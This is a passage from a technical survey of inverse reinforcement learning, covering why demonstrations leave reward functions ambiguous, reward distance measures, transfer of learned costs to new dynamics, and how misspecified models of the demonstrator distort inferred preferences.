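Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with N states and a uniform prior, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps if no reward exceeds a constant divided by N. This guarantees fast sampling only for demonstrators with weak preferences. They argue that the limit on rewards hardly matters because the user can rescale the rewards afterwards, but dividing every reward by N makes the assumed demonstrator much more random. Raising the parameter for the demonstrator's reliability by the same factor would prevent this, but it would also make the bound grow exponentially with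 N.

The experiments used random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The average of the rewards PolicyWalk sampled was much closer to the true reward than the reward Ng and Russell's algorithm returned, and it led to better policies. In a problem with 16 states, the sampled rewards had nearly the same distribution as the rewards that would have produced the demonstration.

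A posterior still cannot resolve the ambiguity. In the three-state example, the probability of the data depends on the costs only through the gap g between the two routes. By Bayes' rule,

p(costs | data) = p(g | data) × p(costs | g).

The second factor comes entirely from the prior, so no amount of data changes it. Suppose the observer starts with independent normal distributions for the three costs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and then learns from unlimited data that g = 1.1. The average costs under the posterior depend on where the prior was centred:

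| Centre of the prior for each cost | "Long" | "Short" | Leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.39 | 0.39 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.36 |
| True costs | 1 | 3 | 1 |

One observer concludes that the demonstrator probably likes leaving B, and the other that the demonstrator probably dislikes it. For both observers, the standard deviation of the cost of leaving B has fallen only from 1 to 0.84. The posterior at least shows this remaining uncertainty, which a single estimate would hide.

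### The average of the set

An agent has to follow some policy, and it can choose one using the average of the candidate costs over the posterior. For any fixed policy, the expected total cost is a weighted sum of the individual costs. Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the optimal policy for the average cost has the lowest expected loss across the posterior, so there is no need to compare policies under each candidate separately.

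Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prefer averaging the candidates to picking one arbitrarily, which works well only if the observer is lucky, or preparing for the worst one, which can be too cautious. But the average depends on how much weight each candidate gets, and they show that a weighting that seems neutral can favour some policies over others.

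The bias appears if the demonstrator can choose between two moves at B. Suppose all four costs are equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The demonstrator would then prefer going through B about 62% of the time, because it can take the lower-cost move there. An observer with this prior therefore expects "long" before seeing any behaviour.

Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the cost-to-go and the penalties instead of the costs. The average, or centroid, then has a simple formula. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the only unknown is the soft cost-to-go w. In every state, the limits let w go as far above zero as below it, so its average is zero and only −λ log π(a|s) remains. The simple version of Fu, Luo and Levine's method returns the same myopic cost.

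If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the centroid of the feasible set is, up to scale and an added constant, a cost of 0 for the demonstrated action and 1 for every other action in a visited state. This is one of the empty explanations described earlier, so averaging removes all information about why the demonstrator acted as it did.

The centroid's optimal policy is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. The centroid is easy to learn because it depends only on the demonstrator's actions, not on the dynamics. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal and visits 16 states, each on at least a tenth of its paths, 58 sufficiently long paths are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

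Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid, then reversed the direction each arrow action moved the agent. Under the new policy, the agent tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the states where the demonstrator had taken them. This policy closely resembled one designed to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, but they did not compare it with what a demonstrator with known goals would have wanted with the directions reversed.

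In *Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baheri (2023) proposes a different centroid and states a theorem that the inferred reward converges to the true one. This theorem cannot hold in general when several rewards produce the same behaviour.

### Imperfect demonstrators

More demonstrators can shrink the set even if none of them is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) added imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dispense with the optimal demonstrator and require only an upper limit, εₖ, on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible total. In terms of costs, a candidate is feasible if some v satisfies the Bellman inequalities and

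Jₖ − E[v(s₀)] ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator,

where Jₖ is the demonstrator's expected total cost and s₀ the starting state. The Bellman inequalities keep v at or below the lowest possible cost-to-go, so the left side is at least the demonstrator's shortfall.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set cannot grow. If the limits are correct, the true cost stays in it. Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how badly the truly optimal policy can score under any remaining reward. One is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The other can be small even when every demonstrator is poor, as long as each wrong reward conflicts with what at least one of them does well.

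The set still contains useless members, such as a constant reward. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a baseline policy known to be worse, such as random actions, by the widest margin. They also suggest adding constraints that penalise actions no demonstrator took, or that use known differences in performance between demonstrators.

Their first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as short cuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a single portal that none of the others knew. The table gives the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, so lower is better:

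| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method fits one reward to all the demonstrations together. When each of 20 demonstrators knows a different portal, 19 of them ignore any given portal, so the fitted reward favors ignoring it. The feasible-set method requires a reward that also explains the behavior of the one demonstrator who uses the portal.

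A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, because it makes every policy optimal. The second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. They then checked how often the learned model rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would score 50% on this test. The feasible-set method's score rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%.

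The main difficulty is choosing the limits εₖ. Limits that are too small can exclude the true reward, and limits that are too large exclude very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

### Distances that ignore shaping

Testing these methods against a known cost requires a way to compare cost functions that ignores harmless differences such as shaping. Simply subtracting one function from the other would make a shaped version of the true cost look wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which first converts each function into a canonical form shared by all its shaped versions.

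For costs that do not depend on the action, *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) gives a formula that we can write as

C(s, s′) = c(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m(s) is the average cost of moving from s to a randomly chosen state, and M is the average of m over random states. Write Φ̄ for the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to m(s) and γΦ̄ − Φ̄ to M. Putting these into the formula makes everything cancel.

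We can check this in the three-state example. The formula also needs costs for jumps that never happen, such as from B to A, so we set these to zero before shaping and choose all three states with equal probability:

| Step | Original cost | Shaped with Φ(B) = 10 | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 10 | −0.53 |
| B to G | 1 | −9 | 0.17 |
| A to G | 3 | 3 | 1.17 |

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. Here the forms are identical, so ρ = 1 and the distance is zero. Doubling every cost would not change ρ, so the distance would still be zero. In the 2020 experiments, EPIC gave equivalent rewards a distance of zero where two other methods did not. The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform.

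Including impossible jumps in the averages is a weakness. If the impossible jump from B to A costs 9 instead of 0, behaviour stays the same, but the canonical cost of moving from A to B changes from −0.53 to 1.27. A learned reward may have arbitrary values for such jumps because its training data contains none. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a distance called DARD, which uses the dynamics to choose more realistic next states for the averages.

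*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances computed by putting each reward into canonical form, dividing it by its size and measuring the difference. One canonical form is the expected cost of an action plus γE[V(s′)] − V(s), where V is the cost-to-go under some fixed policy. If this policy chooses "long" and "short" equally often, V(A) is 2.45 and V(B) is 1. The canonical costs are then −0.55 for "long", 0.55 for "short" and 0 for leaving B. Shaping with Φ(B) = 10 changes V(B) to −9 but gives the same canonical costs, so the distance is again zero. Costs of impossible jumps have no effect because they never enter the expected cost.

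Because the distance divides by size, a cost with a gap of 100 between the routes is also at distance zero from one with a gap of 1.1. This is appropriate for choosing an optimal policy, but a soft-optimal agent would behave very differently under the two costs.

### Decisions across the set

The whole set of candidate costs may be too large to support any decision. Without limits on the costs, the set is unbounded, and Lazzati and Metelli show that every policy then has infinite worst-case loss. Even with limits, the policy with the smallest worst-case loss is generally hard to compute. Methods for estimating the set have also struggled in large state spaces, the problem that *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) addresses. An observer with only a fixed record of behaviour may not know where the actions the demonstrator avoided would have led, and so cannot check all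 the Bellman inequalities. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) concludes that the original feasible set is not an interesting target for learning from such data.

Choosing one candidate does not remove this uncertainty, and a poor choice can harm the resulting policy. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues picked rewards at random from the estimated set, and the resulting policies improved much more slowly with extra data than policies from standard selection rules.

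A large set can still settle a particular question if every candidate gives the same answer, as when all the candidates for the café owner predict the same response to a fixed subsidy. Skalse and colleagues' ambiguity tolerance covers this case. Choosing an action requires less agreement, because candidates can differ on a cost and still lead to the same choice.

Suppose a council could pave the road from B to G in the three-state example, reducing the cost of that step to zero. If costs are between 0 and 3, the demonstrator's behaviour implies that paving saves at most 2.11 per trip. At a price of 2.5 per trip, the council should refuse, whichever candidate is correct. At a price of 1, the right choice depends on which candidate is correct. Paving could waste as much as 1 per trip, while refusing could forgo a net benefit of as much as 1.11, so a council that wanted to minimise its largest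 possible loss would pave. It could also ask the demonstrator whether skipping that step is worth a cost of 1. The answer would tell the council whether to pave without identifying the rest of the cost function.

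## Whether a shaped cost still works when the dynamics change

An engineer may learn a cost in a simulator and then use it on a real robot, and an economist may estimate costs before a reform to predict behaviour after it. Some shaped costs still work in such cases and others fail, depending on whether the cost function takes account of the state the agent actually reaches. Researchers often warn more broadly that shaped costs will fail because shaping preserves behaviour only in the original environment.

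### Swapping two destinations

After the swap in the three-state example, "long" leads straight to G and "short" leads to B, while each action's cost is unchanged.

Now take the cost shaped with Φ(B) = 10. An observer could store it as a cost on states and actions, with 10 for "long", 3 for "short" and −9 for leaving B. Or the observer could store the true cost plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and work out the second part afresh for whatever next state the agent reaches. The two versions are identical in the original environment, but not after the swap:

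| Cost function | "Long", now to G | "Short", now to B and then G |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1 | 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 |
| Shaped, stored on states and actions | 10 | 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −5.1 |
| Shaped, using the actual next state | 1 | 12 + 0.9 × (−9) = 3.9 |

When the cost is defined on states and actions, the agent takes "short" to collect the gain of 9 for leaving B. That gain was only meant to offset a surcharge of 9 for entering B, but the surcharge is still attached to "long", which no longer leads to B. In the bottom row, the surcharge applies to whichever action leads to B, so the agent chooses correctly.

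The 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers the bottom row, because the shaping terms cancel along every path, whatever the dynamics. In the new environment, the potential must still be zero wherever a path can end, and the discount factor must stay the same. For example, with the original destinations but γ = 0.5, the true totals are 1.5 for "long" and 3 for "short", while the shaped cost gives 5.5 and 3, so the agent again chooses wrongly.

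### Where the old dynamics enter

A cost on states and actions can include a potential only as an average over the possible next states, and this is where the old dynamics enter. Write E₀ for an average under the old dynamics and E₁ for one under the new. The shaped cost is then

c(s, a) + γE₀[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

= {c(s, a) + γE₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)} + γ(E₀[Φ(s′)] − E₁[Φ(s′)]).

The part in braces is ordinary shaping in the new environment, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The rest is an error equal to γ times the change in the average potential of the next state. In the example, it adds 9 to the cost of "long" and subtracts 9 from the cost of "short", which turns a true advantage of 2.9 for "long" into a disadvantage of 15.1.

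A smaller potential causes a smaller error. After the swap, the agent still prefers "long" if Φ(B) is below about 1.61. The myopic cost from the simple version of Fu, Luo and Levine's method corresponds to Φ(B) = 1, so an agent with that cost takes "long" 75% of the time, compared with 95% under the true cost. This is the same probability as before the swap, so the agent does reasonably well only because "long" happens to be the better action in both environments.

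Fu and colleagues state their warning for rewards that may depend on the next state, but their example is a reward on states and actions, where the potential is evaluated at the next state under the old dynamics. The warning is correct for that example. However, a state-only cost shaped using the actual next state is a counterexample to their Theorem 5.2, because it is no longer state-only but still leads to the same optimal policy as the unshaped cost under all dynamics. For the same reason, an engineer whose AIRL run has recovered g correctly could also keep h, provided that the training of the new policy evaluates h at the state the agent actually reaches.

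### Steps that never happened

Using the actual next state helps only if the observer has the right costs for the new steps. In the original environment, "long" never led to G and "short" never led to B, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about either step. The successful version above assigns these steps costs of 1 and 12, while the failed version in effect assigns them 10 and 3. Both versions assign the same costs to every step that can happen in the original environment, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. They differ by a successor redistribution.

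Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that for any true cost, any old and new dynamics, and any list of expected costs L(s, a), some successor redistribution of the true cost has exactly the listed expected costs in the new environment, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. This redistribution is undetectable in the old environment.

The proof takes two equations per action. On the icy track, where "short" slips to B 20% of the time, let the true cost be 3 whatever happens. Suppose the chance of slipping rises to 50%. If x is the learned cost of reaching G and y the learned cost of slipping, we need

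0.8x + 0.2y = 3

0.5x + 0.5y = L.

For L = 0 the solution is x = 5 and y = −5. For L = −100 it is roughly x = 72 and y = −272. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

All these costs give the same Q in the old environment, so the theorem applies to any evidence that could be calculated from Q, including every kind of demonstration considered so far. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such evidence is too ambiguous to guarantee transfer. One case they have in mind is moving from a simulator to reality, where the dynamics may differ slightly in many places.

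The theorem sets no limit on the size of the costs, so it makes small changes in the dynamics seem worse than they are. If x and y are known to be between −10 and 10, the expected cost of "short" can be anything from −1.9 to 5.6 when the chance of slipping rises to 50%, but only from 2.84 to 3.09 when it rises to 21%.

This theorem is consistent with the safety of shaping on the next state because the two results concern different changes to the cost. Shaping alone is harmless under new dynamics, but demonstrations can't rule out successor redistribution as well. An observer can rule it out by assuming that the cost depends only on the state and the action, but then the potential has to be averaged over the old dynamics, and shaping with that average fails when the dynamics change. On the grid of 16 squares with 4 moves, the assumption reduces the possible error from as many as 64 arbitrary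 expected costs to 16 unknown values of the potential.

That is an advantage of restricting the cost, but the assumption behind the restriction can be wrong. It implies that "long" costs 1 wherever it leads. If the 1 was actually the cost of entering B, it should apply to "short" after the swap.

Comparisons between paths can replace the assumption in some cases. They determine x and y separately, so the observer can account for any chance of slipping. But if the comparisons include only steps that are possible in the old environment, they give no information about "long" leading to G. Such comparisons help when the new dynamics change how often steps happen, but not when the new dynamics make new steps possible.

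### Small changes

A cost on states and actions transfers exactly to new dynamics only if the observer knows it up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this holds even when the new dynamics are arbitrarily close to the old ones, if the cost must also work under every possible limit on the agent's safety costs. When there is more than one state and the cost is unrestricted, a single demonstrator is never enough to determine it up to a constant.

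Safety limits add another ambiguity. In an example from the same paper, a soft-optimal agent chooses between two options whose true costs differ by 2. It would take the lower-cost option 88% of the time, but a rule limits it to 75%. An observer who ignores the rule infers a difference of 1.1 and predicts that the agent's behavior will stay the same once the rule is removed. If the observer knows about the rule, they can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1.

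A shaped cost that does not transfer exactly can still predict behaviour approximately when the dynamics change slightly. In the three-state example, suppose that each action leads to the other's usual destination with a small probability p. At p = 1%, an agent with the true costs takes "long" 75% of the time, and one with the shaped state-action cost takes it 72% of the time. The shaped cost favours "long" until p reaches about 7%.

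Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact standard with an approximate one. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, its optimal policy falls short of the best possible total by at most ε, measured by the true reward and including the entropy bonus. For one demonstrator observed without error, they bound the shortfall by a constant times

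D² sin²(θ),

where D is the greatest distance between two candidate rewards. The angle θ measures how far the averaged potentials of the old environment point away from those of the new one. It is small when the dynamics are similar, but the bound on sin(θ) also contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent is therefore much more exposed to a small change.

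This is the strongest support in the theory of transfer for leaving the ambiguity unresolved. It requires bounded rewards, because D is otherwise infinite, and it applies only to modest changes in the dynamics.

### How different two training environments must be

Now suppose the observer sees the demonstrator both before and after the swap. Let d be the cost of "short" minus the cost of "long", and let b be the cost of leaving B. The choices before the swap imply that d − 0.9b = 1.1. After the swap, the demonstrator takes "long" 95% of the time, which implies that d + 0.9b = 2.9. Solving the two equations gives d = 2 and b = 1. The observer can now predict the choice for any assignment of destinations, as long as each action's cost stays the same.

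Any pair of environments that passes the rank test is enough when the policies are known, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this no longer holds when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two rooms, which we call warm and cold, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The demonstrator gains 1 for each step spent in the warm room. In the first environment, the next room is cold with probability 75% whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in the cold room raises it by a small amount β.

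The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But at β = 0.01, the demonstrator takes that action 49.8% of the time, and a demonstrator who preferred the cold room would take it 50.2% of the time. An observer would need about 50,000 visits to the cold room for the difference to be twice the standard error. With fewer visits, the observer may well conclude that the demonstrator likes the cold. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the warm room, an agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time and one with the reversed reward stays 36% of the time.

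Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are instead of only checking whether they pass. The reward changes that are undetectable in one environment form a flat subspace, like a line on a map, blurred by sampling error. The true reward is somewhere near both lines, where the blurred strips overlap. This overlap is a small patch if the lines cross at a wide angle and a long sliver if the angle is narrow. In more dimensions there are several angles, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in every environment, so the second smallest is the relevant one.

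If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics with

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and η and σ are constants of the problem. The theorem assumes that the two environments have the same discount factor, but the café owners can still illustrate the geometry. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 the angle is about 15 degrees, and for 0.9 and 0.89 it is 0.3 degrees. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is more than 2,000 times larger for the second pair.

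The bound is too loose to serve as a practical error margin. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1, four actions and rewards of at most 1, two of the factors in its constants alone multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵, and the constants grow as λ shrinks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a sufficient condition for the worst case.

Their experiments suggest that the angle is still a useful guide. Two demonstrators crossed a grid in which wind sometimes pushed them one extra square, north for one and east for the other. The chance of a push ranged from 1% to 100%, and the number of demonstrations from each ranged from a thousand to a million. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and widened the angle. The learned reward was then closer to the true one, and it transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid in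 which each action moved in a direction that had belonged to a different action. The second test is a larger version of the swap at A.

### Which environments to observe

Collecting demonstrations is often harder than changing the environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, takes a fixed list of dynamics and lets the learner choose which to use for the next demonstration. The learner first goes through the whole list. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

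For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the worst shortfall across the listed environments then falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number of environments on the list affects only the first phase. For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound has a second term from parts of the reward that none of the listed environments can reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this term, so the choice of environments matters more than the amount of data.

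In one set of experiments, each method had 100 demonstrations from randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available dynamics. The table gives the worst shortfall over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the middle column the 10 training environments were all about equally different from each other, and in the last column some were much more alike than others:

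| What was learned, and where | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
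| One policy trained to cope with varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In the fifth and sixth rows, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy in both columns, even though better transfer is supposed to be IRL's advantage over copying. Reusing a cost without resolving the ambiguity is therefore risky. Most of the improvement in the middle column came from using several environments. Selecting them carefully mattered more when some differed more than others. When all the available dynamics gave the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well.

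In a separate test, the learner could choose from 100 random mazes. When it chose actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

These results strongly support gathering evidence, but the problems were small and the demonstrators were exactly soft-optimal with a known λ. The version that chose actively from the start did best but has no guarantee.

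### Transfer with an anchor

An analyst with only one environment can instead use an anchor to determine the potential. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) assume this has been done and study how estimation errors carry over to the new environment. The obvious method is to estimate the reward, then solve the new problem as if the estimate were exact. They instead solve both problems together, which removes the leading effect of the fitted reward's failure to satisfy the old environment's equations exactly, though errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

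Both methods were tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using "no treatment" as the anchor. The new environment differed in its dynamics, discount factor and λ. With 2,500 demonstrated episodes, solving the problems together cut the squared error in predicted state values from 83.4 to 6.7 in the hardest setting. The policy improved much less, with its shortfall dropping from 0.171 to 0.168.

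Hao and colleagues measure these errors against the reward that the anchor selects, so their experiment does not test whether the anchor is right. In the café example, a wrong anchor can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose a new licensing rule closes half of all trading cafés at the end of each month, and their owners must pay to set up again. With the true costs, the patient owner of a closed café opens it 13% of the time. An analyst who assumed that the equipment was worthless predicts 29%. This false anchor makes trading look 0.9 cheaper than it is under the new rule.

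### Predictions that every candidate shares

The observer may not need to choose a single cost. For the three-state example, let b be the cost of leaving B. The original behaviour implies that, after the swap, the advantage of "long" is

1.1 + 1.8b.

Every candidate with b above −0.61 therefore gives the right choice. An observer who assumes only that the demonstrator gains nothing from leaving B can rule out the shaped cost with b = −9 and predict "long" without knowing b or seeing a second environment. If all the costs are between 0 and 3, b is at most 2.11, and the demonstrator will take "long" between 75% and 99% of the time (the true figure is 95%).

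## Whether a recovered cost shows what the demonstrator wants

An observer can predict behaviour correctly without knowing the motive behind it. The driver who wants to stay in the lane and the driver who only follows a habit steer identically on the same road, so an observer can forecast their steering there without telling them apart. Helping one of them does require knowing which driver it is. Seeing them drive under a second discount factor would distinguish them, but only for an observer who knows how they turn costs into behaviour. All the identification results so far assume that the observer knows how much the demonstrator discounts, how random its choices are and which dynamics it plans with, and nobody knows these things exactly about a person.

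### Errors in the model of the demonstrator

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the observer's model are harmless. The observer believes that a demonstrator with cost c follows the policy f(c), but it really follows g(c). The observer therefore settles on some cost ĉ for which f(ĉ) equals the observed policy g(c). The error is harmless if ĉ always agrees with c on whatever the user needs, which may be the optimal policies or the ranking of all policies:

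| What the observer assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong amount of randomness |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Only a wrong λ |

If the demonstrator who takes "long" 75% of the time really has λ = 2, the true gap between the routes is 2.2. An observer who assumes λ = 1 recovers costs half their true size but still ranks the routes correctly. If a demonstrator instead takes the better action 60% of the time, however much better it is, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the sizes of the preferences wrong but still identifies the best actions.

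No such tolerance exists for even a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between the recovered and true costs with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. Two cost functions at that distance are nearly unrelated. The guarantee fails because a potential cancels only under the discount factor it was built for, and a successor redistribution cancels only under the original dynamics.

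The result is often less alarming than it looks, because the proof allows costs of any size. In the three-state example, suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.89 when the true value is 0.9, and let b be the cost of leaving B. The true gap under a recovered cost function is then 1.1 − 0.01b, so the recovered costs favour the wrong route only if b exceeds 110. If all the costs are between 0 and 3, the gap is off by about 0.02 at most.

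Larger errors do matter with ordinary costs, and the analyst may not be able to detect them from the data. In the café example, the impatient owner may have behaved as if γ were 0.5 because he expected the landlord to cancel the lease with probability 4/9. If the analyst thinks this owner expects a cancellation with probability 1/3, and so uses 0.6, the equations for the two owners give a set-up cost of 3.72 instead of 3 and a resale price of 2.80 instead of 2. These costs reproduce both owners' behaviour exactly under the analyst's assumptions. The analyst needed to know what the owner believed about the landlord, and the owner's trading decisions don't show it.

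Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. A soft-optimal demonstrator with a gap of 0.01 in favour of "long" takes it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. They acknowledge that their proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent, and suggest excluding very small cost functions. With that restriction, the result matters mainly when preferences are weak.

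They conclude that people should be cautious about using IRL to learn preferences, because no model of human behaviour will be free of error. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward but that more accurate models reduce them.

### Demonstrators who change their minds

IRL methods usually make the error of assuming exponential discounting, the fixed factor γ per step used so far. Behavioural research suggests that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which gives a cost t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the theory to demonstrators who discount this way.

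In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, the benefits that follow cost −30 and going home costs 0. With k = 1, the total discounted cost of buying a membership and then exercising is 1 + 16/2 − 30/3 = −1 at the start, so this plan is better than going straight home. After the purchase, the total for exercising is 16 − 30/2 = 1, so going home is now better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

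People can respond to the reversal in different ways. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the reversal and does not buy one. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and exact optimality would have to conclude that the naïve person does not mind paying for memberships because, under those assumptions, the person planned from the start to buy one and go home.

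Even an observer who knows exactly how the person discounts can't recover the cost. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated types, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour leaves open any change that lowers Q(s, a) by the same amount for every action in a state. This is a generalised form of potential shaping, but it has no simple formula, so they construct the new costs backwards from the end of the task. In the gym example, these two cost functions produce the same behaviour:

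| | Buy | Exercise | Go home from the gym | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 16 | 0 | −30 |
| Shaped | −14 | 46 | 30 | −30 |

Suppose an adviser bases recommendations to this person on steadier preferences, with exponential discounting and γ = 0.9. Under the original costs, joining and exercising has a total cost of 1 + 14.4 − 24.3 = −8.9, so the adviser recommends it. Under the shaped costs, the total is −14 + 41.4 − 24.3 = 3.1, so the adviser recommends staying at home.

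Skalse and Abate show that this happens in nearly every environment where tasks always end, unless the adviser and the demonstrator give the same weight to a cost one step away. For the person at the gym, only γ = 0.5 meets this condition. Even that choice fails in some environments, because the two kinds of discounting differ from the second step onwards.

### Goals and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what behaviour reveals about goals if the observer assumes nothing about how people plan. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and tries to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

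If nothing is assumed about the demonstrator's planner, every reward function is consistent with every observed policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward. Observing more environments can often resolve the shaping ambiguity but not this one, because the planner can be just as arbitrary in all of them.

A helper who acts on such an inference risks a large mistake. For any cost function c, the helper's policy may fall short of the best total under c, under −c, or under both. The two shortfalls add up to the whole range between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them is half that range or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this half-maximal bound from work by Everitt and colleagues. Since behaviour is consistent with both c and −c, the helper cannot rule out the larger shortfall.

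Scientists usually deal with arbitrary explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this does not help. Some useless explanations are among the simplest:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The observed action costs 0, every other action costs 1, and the planner minimises the immediate cost.
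- The observed action costs 0, every other action costs −1, and the planner maximises the immediate cost.

Every compatible pair of a reward function and a planner generates the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the list need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The sign reversal in the last pair can also be applied to the true pair. For example, someone who wants to be fit and plans imperfectly behaves the same way as someone who wants to be unfit but plans, equally imperfectly, for the opposite of what they want. The second description is only slightly longer than the first.

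Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. It has to record, for example, that skipping the gym is a lapse but paying more for a nicer gym is not.

This step is open to dispute. If goals and planning generate a person's behaviour, the shortest program for the policy may be one that simulates them. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer than the true pair, because they add instructions to a program for the policy. The complexity of human planning does not count against this, since the behaviour it produces is complicated too. The extra information about biases does not make the true pair longer than the policy either, because the shortest program for an output can contain information that the output does not reveal.

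The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could write down a useless pair, with no initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to physics. However, physicists can test a law from new starting conditions, while nobody can give a person a better planner and watch what the same goals lead to. A useless pair of planner and goals predicts behaviour as well as the true pair does. It fails only at predicting what the person would choose if they planned better, which a helper needs to know.

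Neither reply removes the sign reversal. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, the reversed goal is about a thousand times less likely when it needs ten extra bits. But the programming language determines how many extra bits are needed, and whether the true goal or the reversed one needs them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the true pair is the shortest of all in a suitably chosen language, but add that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

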